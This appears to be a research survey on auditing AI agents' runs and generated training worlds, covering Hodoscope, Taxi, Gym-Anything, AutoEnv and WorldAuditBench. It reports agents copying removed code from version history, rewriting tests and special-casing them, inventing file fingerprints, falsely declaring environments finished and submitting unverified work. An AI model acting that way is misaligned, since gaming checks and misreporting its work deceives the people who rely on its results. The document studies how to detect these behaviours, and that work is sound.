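Clio gives each conversation one short summary, and its later stages can't use anything the summary omits. Two systems from 2026 treat each step of an agent's run as a separate record, so a long episode doesn't have to fit into two sentences. Hodoscope, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in April, compares groups of agents and shows a reviewer the actions that are unusually common in one group. Taxi, which the company Rival described in a technical report in November, sorts steps into a tree of categories that engineers can search.

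### How Hodoscope compares groups

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Hodoscope* that misbehaviour is often distinctive. If one model has found a way to cheat on a test, its runs should contain actions that are rare in other models' runs. A reviewer can search for these differences without knowing in advance what the cheating looks like.

The system splits each run into actions, each consisting of one tool use and the response. A language model then describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The prompt tells the model to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, and to report failed actions as failures. When an agent displays lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, the summary should be "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The same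 action in another project should get nearly the same summary. The prompt also tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text, since they were meant for the agent.

Removing names helps group similar behaviour, but it would hide repeated details, such as an invented company whose invoices are always in the same folder. An auditor would need a separate question to find that kind of repetition.

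Hodoscope embeds the summaries and uses t-SNE to place them on a two-dimensional map. Like UMAP, t-SNE is designed to keep similar items close together. Unlike Clio, Hodoscope calculates its results on the map, so distortions in the map can affect them.

The next step is to estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. The program places a small bell-shaped hill at the position of every action and averages the hills:

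f_g(p) = (1/n_g) Σᵢ K(p − xᵢ),

where p is a point on the map, n_g is the number of actions in group g, xᵢ is the position of action i, and K is the shape of the hill. Dividing by n_g makes groups of different sizes comparable. The density difference for group g is its own density minus the mean density of the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(G − 1)) Σ f_h(p), summed over all groups h other than g,

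where G is the number of groups.

Suppose an auditor compares episodes from three versions of a world generator. In one part of the map, the agents are editing the file that contains the scoring rule, and the densities there are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02. For the first version,

Δ = 0.06 − (0.01 + 0.02)/2 = 0.045.

The differences for the other two versions are −0.03 and −0.015. This part of the map turns red when the auditor selects the first version and blue when they select either of the others. Clicking on a point opens the original action.

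Because the formula subtracts densities, it favours common behaviour. If the three versions have densities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.26 in another area, the first version's density exceeds the average of the others by 0.05, slightly more than in the example above. But it is only 1.2 times that average, compared with four times in the area where agents edit the scoring rule. An auditor looking for uncommon faults could also colour the map by this ratio, leaving out areas with too few actions for the ratio to be reliable.

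### Choosing which actions to read

A reviewer can explore the map freely or read the actions in an order that Hodoscope suggests. The first suggestion is the action with the highest density difference. After that, the program gives every remaining action a score,

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × (distance from i to the nearest action already chosen),

and picks the highest. The weight w is between 0.1 and 1 where the group is over-represented and between 0 and 0.1 elsewhere.

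For example, suppose the program has just picked an action from a bright red cluster. Another action in the same cluster has a weight of 1 but is only 0.1 units away, so it scores 0.1. An action in a paler red cluster has a weight of 0.6 and is 2 units away, so it scores 1.2. An ordinary action 3 units away with a weight of 0.05 scores 0.15. The program picks the action from the paler cluster, so the reviewer sees a new kind of behaviour instead of a near-copy of the first.

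### What Hodoscope found

Zhong and colleagues tried the system on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. Their most important finding was a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. The project's version history still contained the missing code, so an agent could retrieve it with ordinary commands. When the researchers compared 15 models, they found a cluster of these commands that was unusually common in MiniMax-M2.5's runs.

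After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, while the others lost two each, a drop that could partly be chance. MiniMax-M2.5's time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds after the fix, which supports the explanation that it had been copying the code.

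The other two findings were rediscoveries. In SWE-bench, agents repair known bugs in real software. The first evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used an outdated set-up in which the version history contained the future repairs. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used the command for viewing this history, but they formed a visible cluster when the model was compared with four others.

ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. Several clusters appeared, including one where the agent rewrote the tests and another where it added special cases to satisfy them.

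Zhong and colleagues report that each discovery took less than ten minutes and required them to open at most 12 actions. But they did the reviewing themselves, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what kinds of cheating to expect there.

They also measured how far down the suggested order the first confirmed case of cheating appeared. The table gives averages over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

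| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cheating, as a share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With cheaper, older models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |

Someone reading actions in Hodoscope's order would reach the first case of cheating between 6 and 23 times sooner than someone reading in random order. The saving was smallest on Commit0, where cheating was so common that someone reading at random would have found it after about six actions.

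An auditor will probably have to read more actions than these ranks suggest, because the ranks count only actions from the group known to contain the problem. Someone who didn't know which of the 15 Commit0 models to suspect would have to read the start of all 15 lists, and four actions from each would come to 60.

The reader also has to recognise the cheating. A program decided which actions counted as cheating, using fixed patterns such as edits to a test file. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the history commands from SWE-bench, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they described the exploit. A person reading a single action could make the same mistake, although a whole cluster of such commands in one model's runs would give them another clue.

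### Which parts of the method matter

Comparing groups is the central idea of Hodoscope, but it made a large difference in only one of the three tests. On ImpossibleBench, the first case moved from position 4 to position 62 when the program considered only the density of the group's own actions, and its position varied between trials with a standard deviation of 72. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, the cheating already formed dense clusters within its own group, and the comparison added almost nothing.

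Density helped in all three tests. When Zhong and colleagues ignored it and chose actions only for variety, the average ranks were 11, 149 and 40, all worse than random order. This approach leads a reviewer to isolated oddities at the edges of the map, but the agents cheated in these ways repeatedly.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where removing them moved the first case from position 3 to position 31. Without summaries, two actions may land close together because they involve the same software, even if the agents were doing different things. Less capable models produced summaries and embeddings that worked about as well as the originals, so an auditor may not need an expensive model for these steps.

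Once a reviewer has found a fault, the reviewer can add examples of it to the prompt of a model that screens every episode. Zhong and colleagues tried this with six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench. They measured the chance that the screening model gave a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Adding the examples raised this chance from 62 to 68 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 97 to 93 per cent for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent, the share of cheating runs that the stronger model caught also fell, from 86 to 58 per cent. The examples may have made it worse at detecting other kinds of cheating, so an auditor should test a screener with and without the examples on planted records before using it.

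### Faults that every group shares

A fault that is equally common in every group produces no density difference. If all three versions of the generator have a density of 0.03 at some point on the map, each version's difference is 0.03 − 0.03 = 0. This could easily happen with generated worlds, because successive versions of a generator may write scoring rules the same way.

The auditor can deal with this by choosing a comparison group that probably lacks the fault. One option is a set of worlds that people have checked by hand. Another is a new set of runs in the same worlds with a stricter scoring rule. The auditor can also compare an early stage of training with a later one, since the agent may not have learned the shortcut by the early stage. Comparing stages won't help if the fault is in the simulator and affects every episode from the beginning.

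Skipped work is harder to see than forbidden actions. When agents in one group write their reports without opening the invoices, that group will have a blue area where the comparison group has many actions that open invoices. The suggested reading order gives blue areas very little weight, and they may contain no actions to read. The auditor should therefore also select the comparison group and ask why the actions in its red areas are missing from the other group.

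Many differences between groups are harmless. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 126 pairings of a language model with a framework, the software that supplies the model's tools and workflow. When they changed only the framework, every feature they measured of the agents' actions differed considerably. If a new version of a world generator also gives the agent different tools, the density map may mostly show the effect of the tools.

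The mix of tasks can mislead in the same way. Suppose one version of the generator produces four times as many invoice tasks as another. The map will show opening invoices as distinctive of that version, even if the agent behaves identically in every invoice task. Comparing the versions separately for each type of task avoids this.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, use a statistical correction when the groups don't match. For each measured behaviour, such as the share of steps spent planning, they fit the model

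y = μ + task effect + framework effect + language-model effect + remainder,

and then subtract the estimated task and framework effects. An auditor could put the version of the generator in place of the language model. The correction needs some overlap between the groups. If one version produced all the invoice tasks and another produced all the calendar tasks, no calculation could separate the effect of the version from that of the task.

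### How Taxi organises steps

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for collections so large that having a language model read every run would cost too much. It embeds each step without summarizing it first. In the simplest version of the system, k-means groups the embeddings, and a language model names each cluster after reading a small sample from it. Steps that arrive later join the nearest existing cluster.

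Engineers can also define categories with text patterns, such as the name of a tool or the wording of an error message. A step that matches no pattern stays unassigned. An experimental option uses a decision model, which answers a multiple-choice or yes/no question with probabilities, without explanation. One tree can combine these methods at different levels. For example, a pattern could select all the failed searches, and k-means could then divide them into clusters.

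A coding agent can improve the first set of clusters. It reads steps from the centre and edge of each cluster, splits clusters that contain several activities, and merges near-duplicates. It then names all the clusters together so the names are easy to tell apart. Reading steps from the edge should help it notice the less common activities in a cluster, which Clio's labels can miss.

Taxi calls its tree of clusters a taxonomy and gives every published taxonomy a permanent version number. Changing the categories requires publishing a new version. The data has its own version numbers, so an auditor can sort this week's episodes into last month's categories and know that any change in the proportions comes from the episodes.

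However, old categories can hide a new fault. K-means assigns a new kind of step to the nearest cluster even if the match is poor, and the cluster keeps its old label. Dar acknowledges that an outdated taxonomy can misrepresent new data. An auditor could watch for a rise in the average distance between new steps and their cluster centres, and periodically build a new taxonomy for comparison.

Taxi also lets people use SQL to search the text and metadata of the steps. Dar demonstrates this on SastBench, a benchmark he helped create, in which agents decide whether a security warning about code is genuine. Four agents judged the same 2,737 warnings, in 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings, compared with the roughly 120 expected if their errors were unrelated.

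Of these 574 warnings, 265 came from a single software project. The benchmark labels only 5 per cent of that project's warnings as genuine, but the agents called 58 per cent of them genuine. The code they cited looked vulnerable, so the benchmark's labels may be wrong. This finding came from queries and a text search, without clustering. An auditor of generated worlds could run the same query by seed, since a seed may contain a fault if several different agents fail in its worlds.

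Once engineers understand a fault, they can save a check that looks for it in future runs. The check can include past runs known to have failed. If it doesn't classify them as failures, Taxi reports an error in the check, even if the current data would have passed. Taxi also distinguishes a pass from a "skip", which means there were no relevant runs to test. An auditor needs both safeguards, because otherwise a broken check, or one with no relevant runs to test, can produce the same result as a fault-free collection.

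### Reading clustered steps as a state machine

After Taxi has assigned the steps to clusters, each run becomes a sequence of cluster names. An engineer can then draw the runs as a state machine, a diagram in which each cluster is a state and the arrows show how often one state follows another. The probability of moving from state i to state j is

P(j | i) = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times that a step in cluster i comes directly before a step in cluster j.

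In the office example, suppose the agent reads the task once in each of 1,000 invoice episodes. It opens an invoice next in 210 episodes and goes straight to writing the report in the other 790. The arrow from "read the task" to "write the report" has a probability of 0.79, so the auditor can see at once that the agent skips the invoices in most episodes.

In Dar's SastBench example, which had 29 kinds of behaviour, knowing the current step reduced uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, like narrowing 18 equally likely possibilities to 10. Knowing the previous step as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits, so simple arrows from one step to the next described these agents reasonably well on average.

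An auditor who looks only at simple arrows can still miss a fault that depends on something much earlier. If the agent checks its calendar just before writing the report, the arrow from "check the calendar" to "write the report" doesn't show whether the agent ever opened an invoice. The auditor can check this by searching for episodes that contain a report but no opened invoice.

The sequences can also point to problems with the agent's tools. Runs that reached SastBench's 20-step limit contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a name is defined in the code. Dar concludes that the lookup tool needs fixing, not the language model.

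### What evidence there is for Taxi

Dar's evaluation consists of the SastBench example and five short accounts from Taxi's users. In one, a cluster of empty search results led engineers to a tool that wrongly reported no matches for valid search patterns. The agents had tried alternatives and often finished their tasks, so the problem hadn't shown up in their success rates. In another, a cluster of nearly identical login failures exposed an expired credential that affected many runs. Most of the five discoveries came from plain k-means.

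These accounts show that clusters of steps can reveal faults in an agent's surroundings. But Dar doesn't say how many clusters engineers had to look through to find these faults, or how many others they missed. The report includes no test of whether steps landed in the right clusters and no comparison with other systems. It says that Taxi scales to millions of steps, but its largest worked example has 87,140, and it gives no timings for clustering. The decision-model features haven't been tested end to end.

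The SastBench example suggests that embeddings of raw steps capture the subject of the code more than the agent's behaviour. A taxonomy built from text patterns divided the steps by behaviour, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. When Dar kept the broad divisions by tool but clustered the embeddings within each one, the groups reflected the subject of the code, such as database queries or web redirects. This is consistent with Hodoscope performing worse on SWE-bench without summaries. Clustering raw steps takes little compute and shows what the agents worked on, but an auditor looking for shortcuts will probably need summaries or text patterns as well.

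### What long records cost

The main cost of summarising an episode is having a model read it. At the 2024 prices in Anthropic's cost estimate for Clio, a 100-token summary of a 100,000-token episode costs

100,000 × $0.25/1,000,000 + 100 × $1.25/1,000,000 ≈ $0.025,

or about $2,500 for 100,000 episodes. The summary itself accounts for only about $12 of that.

In 2026, Hodoscope processed 11,855 actions, averaging 11,000 characters each, for about $35, including embeddings, with GPT-5.2 as the summariser. At roughly four characters per token, that is about $1.07 per million tokens. A 100,000-token episode would contain about 36 such actions and cost about $0.11, so 100,000 episodes would cost nearly $11,000. This figure is higher mostly because Hodoscope used a more capable model than Claude 3 Haiku, and the cheaper models in its tests would lower the cost.

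Splitting an episode into steps adds little to the cost by itself, because the model still processes each step only once. The cost rises when the model also needs the surrounding steps to interpret what the agent was doing. Zhao and colleagues gave their labelling model the eight previous steps along with each step it labelled, so in a 36-step episode it would process each step eight times on average. At Clio's 2024 prices, that would cost about $0.20 per episode, or $20,000 for 100,000 episodes, unless the provider charged less for repeated text.

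| Method | Cost per 100,000-token episode | Cost for 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per episode, 2024 prices | $0.025 | $2,500 |
| One summary per step, GPT-5.2 in 2026 | $0.11 | $11,000 |
| Each step read with the eight before it, 2024 prices | $0.20 | $20,000 |

Taxi's basic method avoids these costs because an embedding model processes each step and a language model reads only the samples used to name clusters. An auditor can save money similarly by embedding every step first and paying for summaries only in clusters that look suspicious or have an unexpected average reward.

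Clustering steps instead of whole episodes also gives people more labels to read. At 36 steps each, 100,000 episodes produce 3.6 million steps. With an average of 100 records per cluster, people would have 36,000 labels to read, compared with 1,000 if each record were a whole episode. Larger clusters may be acceptable for steps, since many steps are routine actions such as opening a file.

### Whole episodes or single steps

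Clustering single steps works better than clustering summaries of whole runs when the fault is an action, such as copying an answer from the version history. A summary could easily leave out one such command among dozens of ordinary ones. If each step has its own record, the command can cluster with the same command from other runs.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *FileGram* that early summaries lose this kind of detail. They tested how well different memory systems could describe a computer user's habits from 640 simulated sessions. A system that stored individual file operations and the changes made to each file answered 59.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Systems that worked directly from the context, or first turned the sessions into narratives, answered at most 48 to 50 per cent correctly. The systems also differed in other ways, so the loss of detail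 may not explain the whole gap.

Clustering whole episodes works better than clustering steps when the fault is an omission or depends on several steps. Writing a report is the same action whether or not the agent has read the invoices, so step clustering puts honest and dishonest reports together. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, found a similar problem when they had a model label the behaviour in each turn of a failed software repair. In its last turn, the agent concluded that its changes were in place, said it would be wise to test them, noted that it couldn't, and submitted anyway. None of these labels is suspicious alone, but together they show that the agent submitted unverified work.

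Gao and colleagues then searched 32 more runs for cases where the agent recognised a limit like this and submitted. They found this in four of the 16 failed runs and one of the 16 successful ones. So the pattern recurs, but there are too few cases to show that it predicts failure.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by labelling the steps and then describing each run by its labels. Zhao and colleagues did this for 27,803 runs totalling 947,383 steps. They used the labels to calculate 211 numbers for each run, including measures of how often each behaviour occurred, which behaviours occurred together, which followed which, and whether they came early or late.

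In the office example, an honest episode might consist of reading the task, opening three invoices, sorting them and writing the report. The share of steps that open invoices is then three out of six, or half. An episode with the shortcut consists only of reading the task and writing the report, so its share is zero. K-means applied to these shares would separate the two kinds of episode, even though every step in the second also appears in the first.

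Zhao and colleagues were looking for stable traits of language models, so they dropped measurements that didn't separate the models consistently across tasks. An auditor shouldn't copy this step, because it would remove patterns such as a fault that affects only invoice tasks.

These measurements can also mean different things in different groups. Ma and colleagues found that a lower error rate went with more solved tasks in 47 combinations of model and framework, and with fewer in 48. In some frameworks, a run of errors meant the agent was stuck, while in others it meant the agent was persistently testing and repairing its work. A high error rate in a cluster is therefore a reason to read some of its episodes, but not enough to reject the worlds they came from.

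### K-means or HDBSCAN

Results on agents are less encouraging for HDBSCAN, which can leave unusual records unassigned and seemed promising for generated worlds. In Hodoscope's tests, Zhong and colleagues used it to find actions that didn't fit the clusters of the other groups. On SWE-bench, it reached the first case of cheating at position 87, later than random order did, even though they had chosen its minimum cluster size using the correct answers. The best size ranged from 2 to 256 across the three collections, so an auditor without the answers could easily pick a worse one.

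Zhong and colleagues compared HDBSCAN with density differences as ways to rank suspicious actions. They didn't compare HDBSCAN with k-means, so their result doesn't show which of those two gives a better overview.

In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), k-means matched the documents' known categories much better than HDBSCAN, which left up to 49 per cent of the documents unassigned with one embedding model and nearly 74 per cent with another. The researchers suggest that the documents blended into one another without clear gaps, and Anthropic gives the same explanation for why k-means worked well on conversations. If HDBSCAN left half of 100,000 episodes unassigned, the list of unusual episodes would be too long to read.

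HDBSCAN may work better on many attempts at the same task, where agents repeat similar steps. *Divergent Paths* (2026) applies it to up to 50 runs of one task at a time. Each record combines the embeddings of an action and the resulting observation, and a cluster needs at least five steps. Unassigned steps go into a single extra state, so each run can still be read as a path. In an audit, this would put a strange simulator response in the same state as a harmless typing error, so the auditor would have to read the unassigned steps individually.

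*SARL* (2026), a method for training models to reason, uses both algorithms. It applies k-means to the steps of mathematical solutions, which tend to follow a regular order, and HDBSCAN to the steps of open-ended answers, which vary more. The researchers chose each algorithm based on their experience with that setting, and the steps they clustered were parts of a model's reasoning, not actions in an environment.

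K-means is the safer choice for a first overview of generated episodes because it assigns every record to a cluster and lets the auditor set the number of clusters. HDBSCAN is worth trying within a single seed, where repeated steps are more likely to form dense groups. The auditor should check what share of the steps HDBSCAN leaves unassigned before treating those steps as possible faults.

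## How generated environments are checked now, and what a clustering pipeline should read

Clustering an agent's steps shows what the agent did. To judge the environment itself, an auditor also needs to know whether the software starts properly, whether the agent can finish the task and what the reward depends on. Developers mostly test these things one environment at a time, and their results show which information about an environment is reliable enough to cluster.

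### An auditor that checks the builder's claims

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses language models to turn ordinary software into training environments. A creation agent writes scripts that install a program, load realistic data and set up the starting point for each task. The agent's reports on its work were unreliable. It might declare an environment finished when the program was stuck on a set-up screen, or fill a database with placeholder data.

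The team therefore makes the creation agent hand over evidence, such as screenshots and logs. A second agent compares this evidence with a checklist, inspects the scripts and runs the environment if necessary. It sends the creation agent a list of problems to fix, and the cycle repeats.

In a comparison on ten applications, audits by the model that had built the environment and audits by a different model both found the critical problems, but the different model found 2.1 more problems per environment on average, mostly of low or moderate severity. In a medical laboratory system, the model that had built the environment accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the script and found that the data was hard-coded, although comments in the script listed health authorities as its source.

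A summariser that reads such a script might repeat the false comment. A clustering pipeline should therefore read evidence from the running world, such as the opening screen, along with the builder's description.

An agent wrote five tasks for each of 200 applications by using the software. A cheaper model then used these as examples to write 75 more per application without running anything. The team launched every task and had a model compare the opening screen with the task description. After this check and the removal of near-duplicates, 12,103 of roughly 16,000 tasks remained. In a test on ten applications, 88.9 per cent of the tasks written with examples started correctly, against 55.2 per cent of those written without them. The check covers only the opening screen, so it doesn't show whether a task can be finished.

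For scoring, Aggarwal and colleagues extract the correct answers from the set-up scripts, which the agent being tested can't see. A model then uses these answers to fill in a checklist. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 93.3 per cent of 60 runs, compared with 81.7 per cent for a model that gave a single verdict without a checklist and 43.3 per cent for checking programs written by a model. The programs disagreed with humans mostly because they couldn't read the files the agent had produced. An auditor should therefore test a generated checking program on episodes with known outcomes before relying on it.

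A second checklist looks for shortcuts. It flagged 21 high-scoring runs out of about 3,000, and 15 of the flags were correct. In one flagged run, an agent doing forensic work followed the right procedure but invented the file fingerprints in its report instead of copying them from the screen. We can't tell from these results how many shortcuts the checklist missed.

Nearly all of this work checks one world at a time. Two steps deal with the collection as a whole: choosing software to cover all 22 major occupation groups in US statistics, and removing near-duplicate tasks. Neither would reveal a broken reward repeated across hundreds of differently worded tasks.

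### Tests that a world has to pass

AutoEnv, the system that writes worlds as programs, also checks each one separately. First, a simple agent plays briefly to catch crashes. Next, the system generates up to 15 levels, and a program written for that world checks basic properties, such as whether the goal is reachable. Finally, a weaker and a stronger language model both play. If the weaker model consistently gets more reward, the system discards the world because its rewards don't seem to reflect skill.

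Zhang and colleagues report that of the 35 worlds that failed, this last stage removed 22, ten didn't run properly, and three couldn't produce valid levels.

A language model had written all 100 themes. A person checked 25 of them for gaps and contradictions, and the model revised them based on that review. For example, one theme about escaping from a dream mentioned rooms with "weird physics", and the revision specified what each kind of room did to the doors, where the key could appear and what earned the reward. Eighty per cent of the reviewed themes led to a world that passed every stage, compared with 60 per cent of the other 75. The two groups contained different themes, and with only 25 in one group, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points. Still, reviewing themes takes little effort, and it scales better than reviewing worlds when a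 generator makes many worlds from each theme.

Comparing models can catch random rewards, but a stronger model may also be better at finding a shortcut, and then the faulty world passes. One example may be a published world in which the agent trades goods and currencies between dimensions, with the stated aim of maximising profit. GPT-5 scored 138.84 per cent of the estimated maximum, while no other model exceeded 54 per cent. The reward adds up every gain without subtracting later losses, so an agent that gains and then loses ten credits twenty times is rewarded for 200 credits of profit despite making none.

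Zhang and colleagues attribute scores above 100 per cent to a cautious estimate of the maximum, and say the reward has no bug or leak. But the environment rewards repeated gains and losses rather than profit, so training on it could teach the agent to trade back and forth. An auditor should read any episode that scores above the supposed maximum.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

*WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can find a fault in a world by exploring it. The benchmark has 213 tasks across 13 three-dimensional environments, with one fault planted in each task. An agent had 40 actions to move around, test objects and look again at earlier views before it reported what was wrong. In a cheaper two-stage method, a small game-playing model explored for 60 seconds, and a language model then looked for the fault in the recording. The table shows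 the percentage of faults found by people and by GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five models that explored for themselves.

| Kind of fault | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra, exploring | GPT-6 Astra, reading a recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static physics | A chair floats above the floor | 89.8 | 59.3 | 20.3 |
| Interactive physics | The agent can walk through a wall | 81.3 | 29.3 | 17.1 |
| Spatial consistency | An object changes as the viewer moves | 76.3 | 45.1 | 25.5 |
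| Temporal consistency | An object vanishes while the agent looks away | 78.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Semantic consistency | An object doesn't fit the historical setting | 88.6 | 68.2 | 13.6 |
| All | | 83.4 | 42.3 | 16.4 |

These results are for single worlds and probably overstate what a model would find in a real audit. The agents knew what type of fault to look for and had seen an example of it. When Jiang and colleagues withheld both the type and the example on 126 of the tasks, the success rate of another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 33.3 to 15.9 per cent. When they planted three faults in a scene, it found all three in only two of 42 runs. Every task also contained a fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would report a fault in a world that has none.

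Like the two-stage method, a clustering pipeline reads episodes that have already ended, so it can't go back and push against a suspicious wall. But it can compare thousands of episodes, and a fault that looks ambiguous in one recording may become obvious when it recurs. An auditor could combine clustering with live exploration by sending an agent into one world from each cluster. GPT-6 Astra cost about $3 per task when it explored, so exploring 100,000 worlds would cost nearly $300,000, while exploring one from each of 1,000 clusters would cost about $3,000.

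### Judging a whole pool of environments

Of these four studies, only Zhu and colleagues' study of 200 visual environments focuses mainly on a distribution. They assembled the environments from existing collections, so their results concern a training mix rather than the output of one generator.

Their first experiment didn't show whether larger mixtures did worse only because the agent practised less on each environment. They ran another in which every environment supplied 256 training samples, however many environments there were. The success rate on new levels of familiar environments peaked at 66.3 per cent with 40 environments and fell to 42.1 per cent with 160. On environments the agent had never trained on, it peaked at 36.4 per cent with 60 and fell to 23.6 per cent with 160. Less practice on each environment therefore can't fully explain why larger mixtures did worse.

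To choose a smaller set, Zhu and colleagues start with an empty one and keep adding the environment with the highest value of

gain = new abilities − overlap − conflict.

The first term is the weighted number of abilities that the environment calls for and the chosen set lacks. Overlap is its similarity to the most similar environment already chosen. Conflict comes from the gradients, which are the directions in which training on each environment would change the model:

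conflict = max(0, −cos(g₁, g₂)),

taking the largest value over the environments already chosen. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ point in opposite directions, the conflict is 1, and practice on one environment tends to undo what the model learned from the other. If they point the same way or are unrelated, it is 0.

This procedure selected 30 environments. A model trained on those 30 did slightly better on unfamiliar environments than one trained on all 170 available, with equal practice on each environment. Its success rate was 21.0 per cent against 20.5 on single-turn tasks, and its score was 12.2 against 9.8 on multi-turn tasks. The larger set required more than five times as much training data.

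None of the four projects did a Clio-style analysis of a world generator's output. Aggarwal and colleagues came closest. They had a model summarise about 3,000 runs by one agent, then combined the summaries into 15 recurring patterns. In failed runs, for example, the agent spent 78 per cent of its steps retrying actions that had had no effect, compared with 39 per cent in successful runs. The researchers wanted to understand the agent, but the same figures could also point to a fault in the environment, such as a broken button.

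Zhu and colleagues also describe earlier projects that used embeddings to remove duplicate tasks, measured how widely topics were spread, or clustered the seeds of generated games. These methods are useful in a distribution audit, but they depend mostly on descriptions of the worlds.

### Similar descriptions and similar worlds

Three made-up worlds show two ways descriptions can mislead. Two are kitchens where the agent has to boil an egg and serve it, and the third is a laboratory where it has to heat a sample and deliver it.

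| World | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for delivering without heating | Reward for heating and delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A text embedding puts the two kitchens together because they have the same description, even though the second has a broken reward. The laboratory works exactly like the first kitchen but ends up elsewhere.

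It is possible to say precisely what "works exactly like" means. Let T₁(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s of the first world, and let R₁(s, a) be the reward. A second world has the same rules if we can rename every state with a function φ and every action with a function ψ, one to one, so that

T₂(φ(s), ψ(a)) = φ(T₁(s, a)) and R₂(φ(s), ψ(a)) = R₁(s, a).

Here φ turns "raw egg" into "cold sample", and ψ turns "boil" into "heat". (This version assumes that the environments have no randomness and that their starting and ending states also correspond.) No such renaming connects the two kitchens, because serving a raw egg earns a reward in only one of them.

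However, worlds with the same rules aren't always equivalent for an agent that reads. AutoEnv keeps a world's rules separate from its presentation, so Zhang and colleagues could test this by reversing the displayed symbols or values in three worlds while leaving the rules and rewards alone. In a grid world, open squares appeared as "#" and walls as ".", while the instructions still said the opposite. Performance fell by an average of 68.8 per cent across the three worlds. In the grid world, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out from its own moves that the symbols were reversed, but it never reached the treasure in time.

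The eight worlds with reversed meanings in the published collection don't provide the same comparison, because each has its own theme and rules. Models scored higher on them than on the other 28, averaging 40.7 per cent against 34.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generator had probably made those eight simpler. An auditor who looked only at those averages would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of wording.

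So the pipeline needs to record a world's wording, its rules and the agent's behaviour separately. Zhu and colleagues give some evidence about which of the three is most useful for choosing training environments. They used several methods to select sets of environments, trained the same model on each set and tested it on 30 unfamiliar environments.

| How they chose the training set | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks | Average relative gain |
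|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8 | 9.5 | |
| At random, spread across human categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2% |
| Embeddings of descriptions | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.8% |
| Embeddings of code | 18.6 | 9.9 | 19.5% |
| Ability profiles, ignoring conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 | 2.8% |
| Ability profiles and conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3% |

Descriptions and code may not be as superficial as Zhu and colleagues conclude from the last row. The row above it shows that, without the gradients, the profiles built from agents' behaviour did no better overall than descriptions, and worse than code. A fair test would add the gradient information to the methods based on descriptions and code, which never had it. The multi-turn scores also come from only ten environments. The results do support reading the code as well as the description, since the code contains the rules.

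Another way to compare two environments is to train on one and test on the other. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to rotate a grid of numbers shown as an image, its score on reading such a grid in a spiral rose from 18.8 to 45.8. Training on the spiral task itself gave 43.5, so either environment could largely replace the other. This measures overlap directly, but comparing every pair would require a training run for each environment, which is feasible for six environments but not for 100,000.

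### Facets that describe how a world works

For worlds written as programs, the auditor can often compute a facet by running the world instead of asking a model about it. Five facets seem particularly useful.

| Facet | Question | What running the world can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What does each action change? | The changes in every state that the test visits |
| Reward condition | What has to happen for the agent to get the reward? | Which steps of a known solution the reward depends on |
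| Reachable outcomes | How can an episode end, and with what reward? | All endings in a small world, a sample in a large one |
| Solvability | Can an agent complete the task as intended? | Yes, if one run does so, but failed runs don't prove that it can't |
| Shortcut | Can an agent get full reward without doing the task? | Yes, if a deliberately lazy agent succeeds |

A program can test the reward condition by removing steps from a known solution one at a time. In the office example, the solution is to open the invoices, sort them and write the report. The agent gets no reward if it skips the report, but still gets the full reward if it skips the sorting. A language model can then read the task description and list the steps that should matter. Any listed step that doesn't affect the reward is a possible fault, and the auditor can cluster worlds by these mismatches, whatever their subject.

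The known solution could come from a strong agent's successful run, once someone has checked that the agent did the work, or from the set-up scripts, as in Gym-Anything. The auditor can look for other shortcuts with agents that need no solution, such as one that does nothing and one that immediately claims to have finished. These tests take few steps, but they find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to try.

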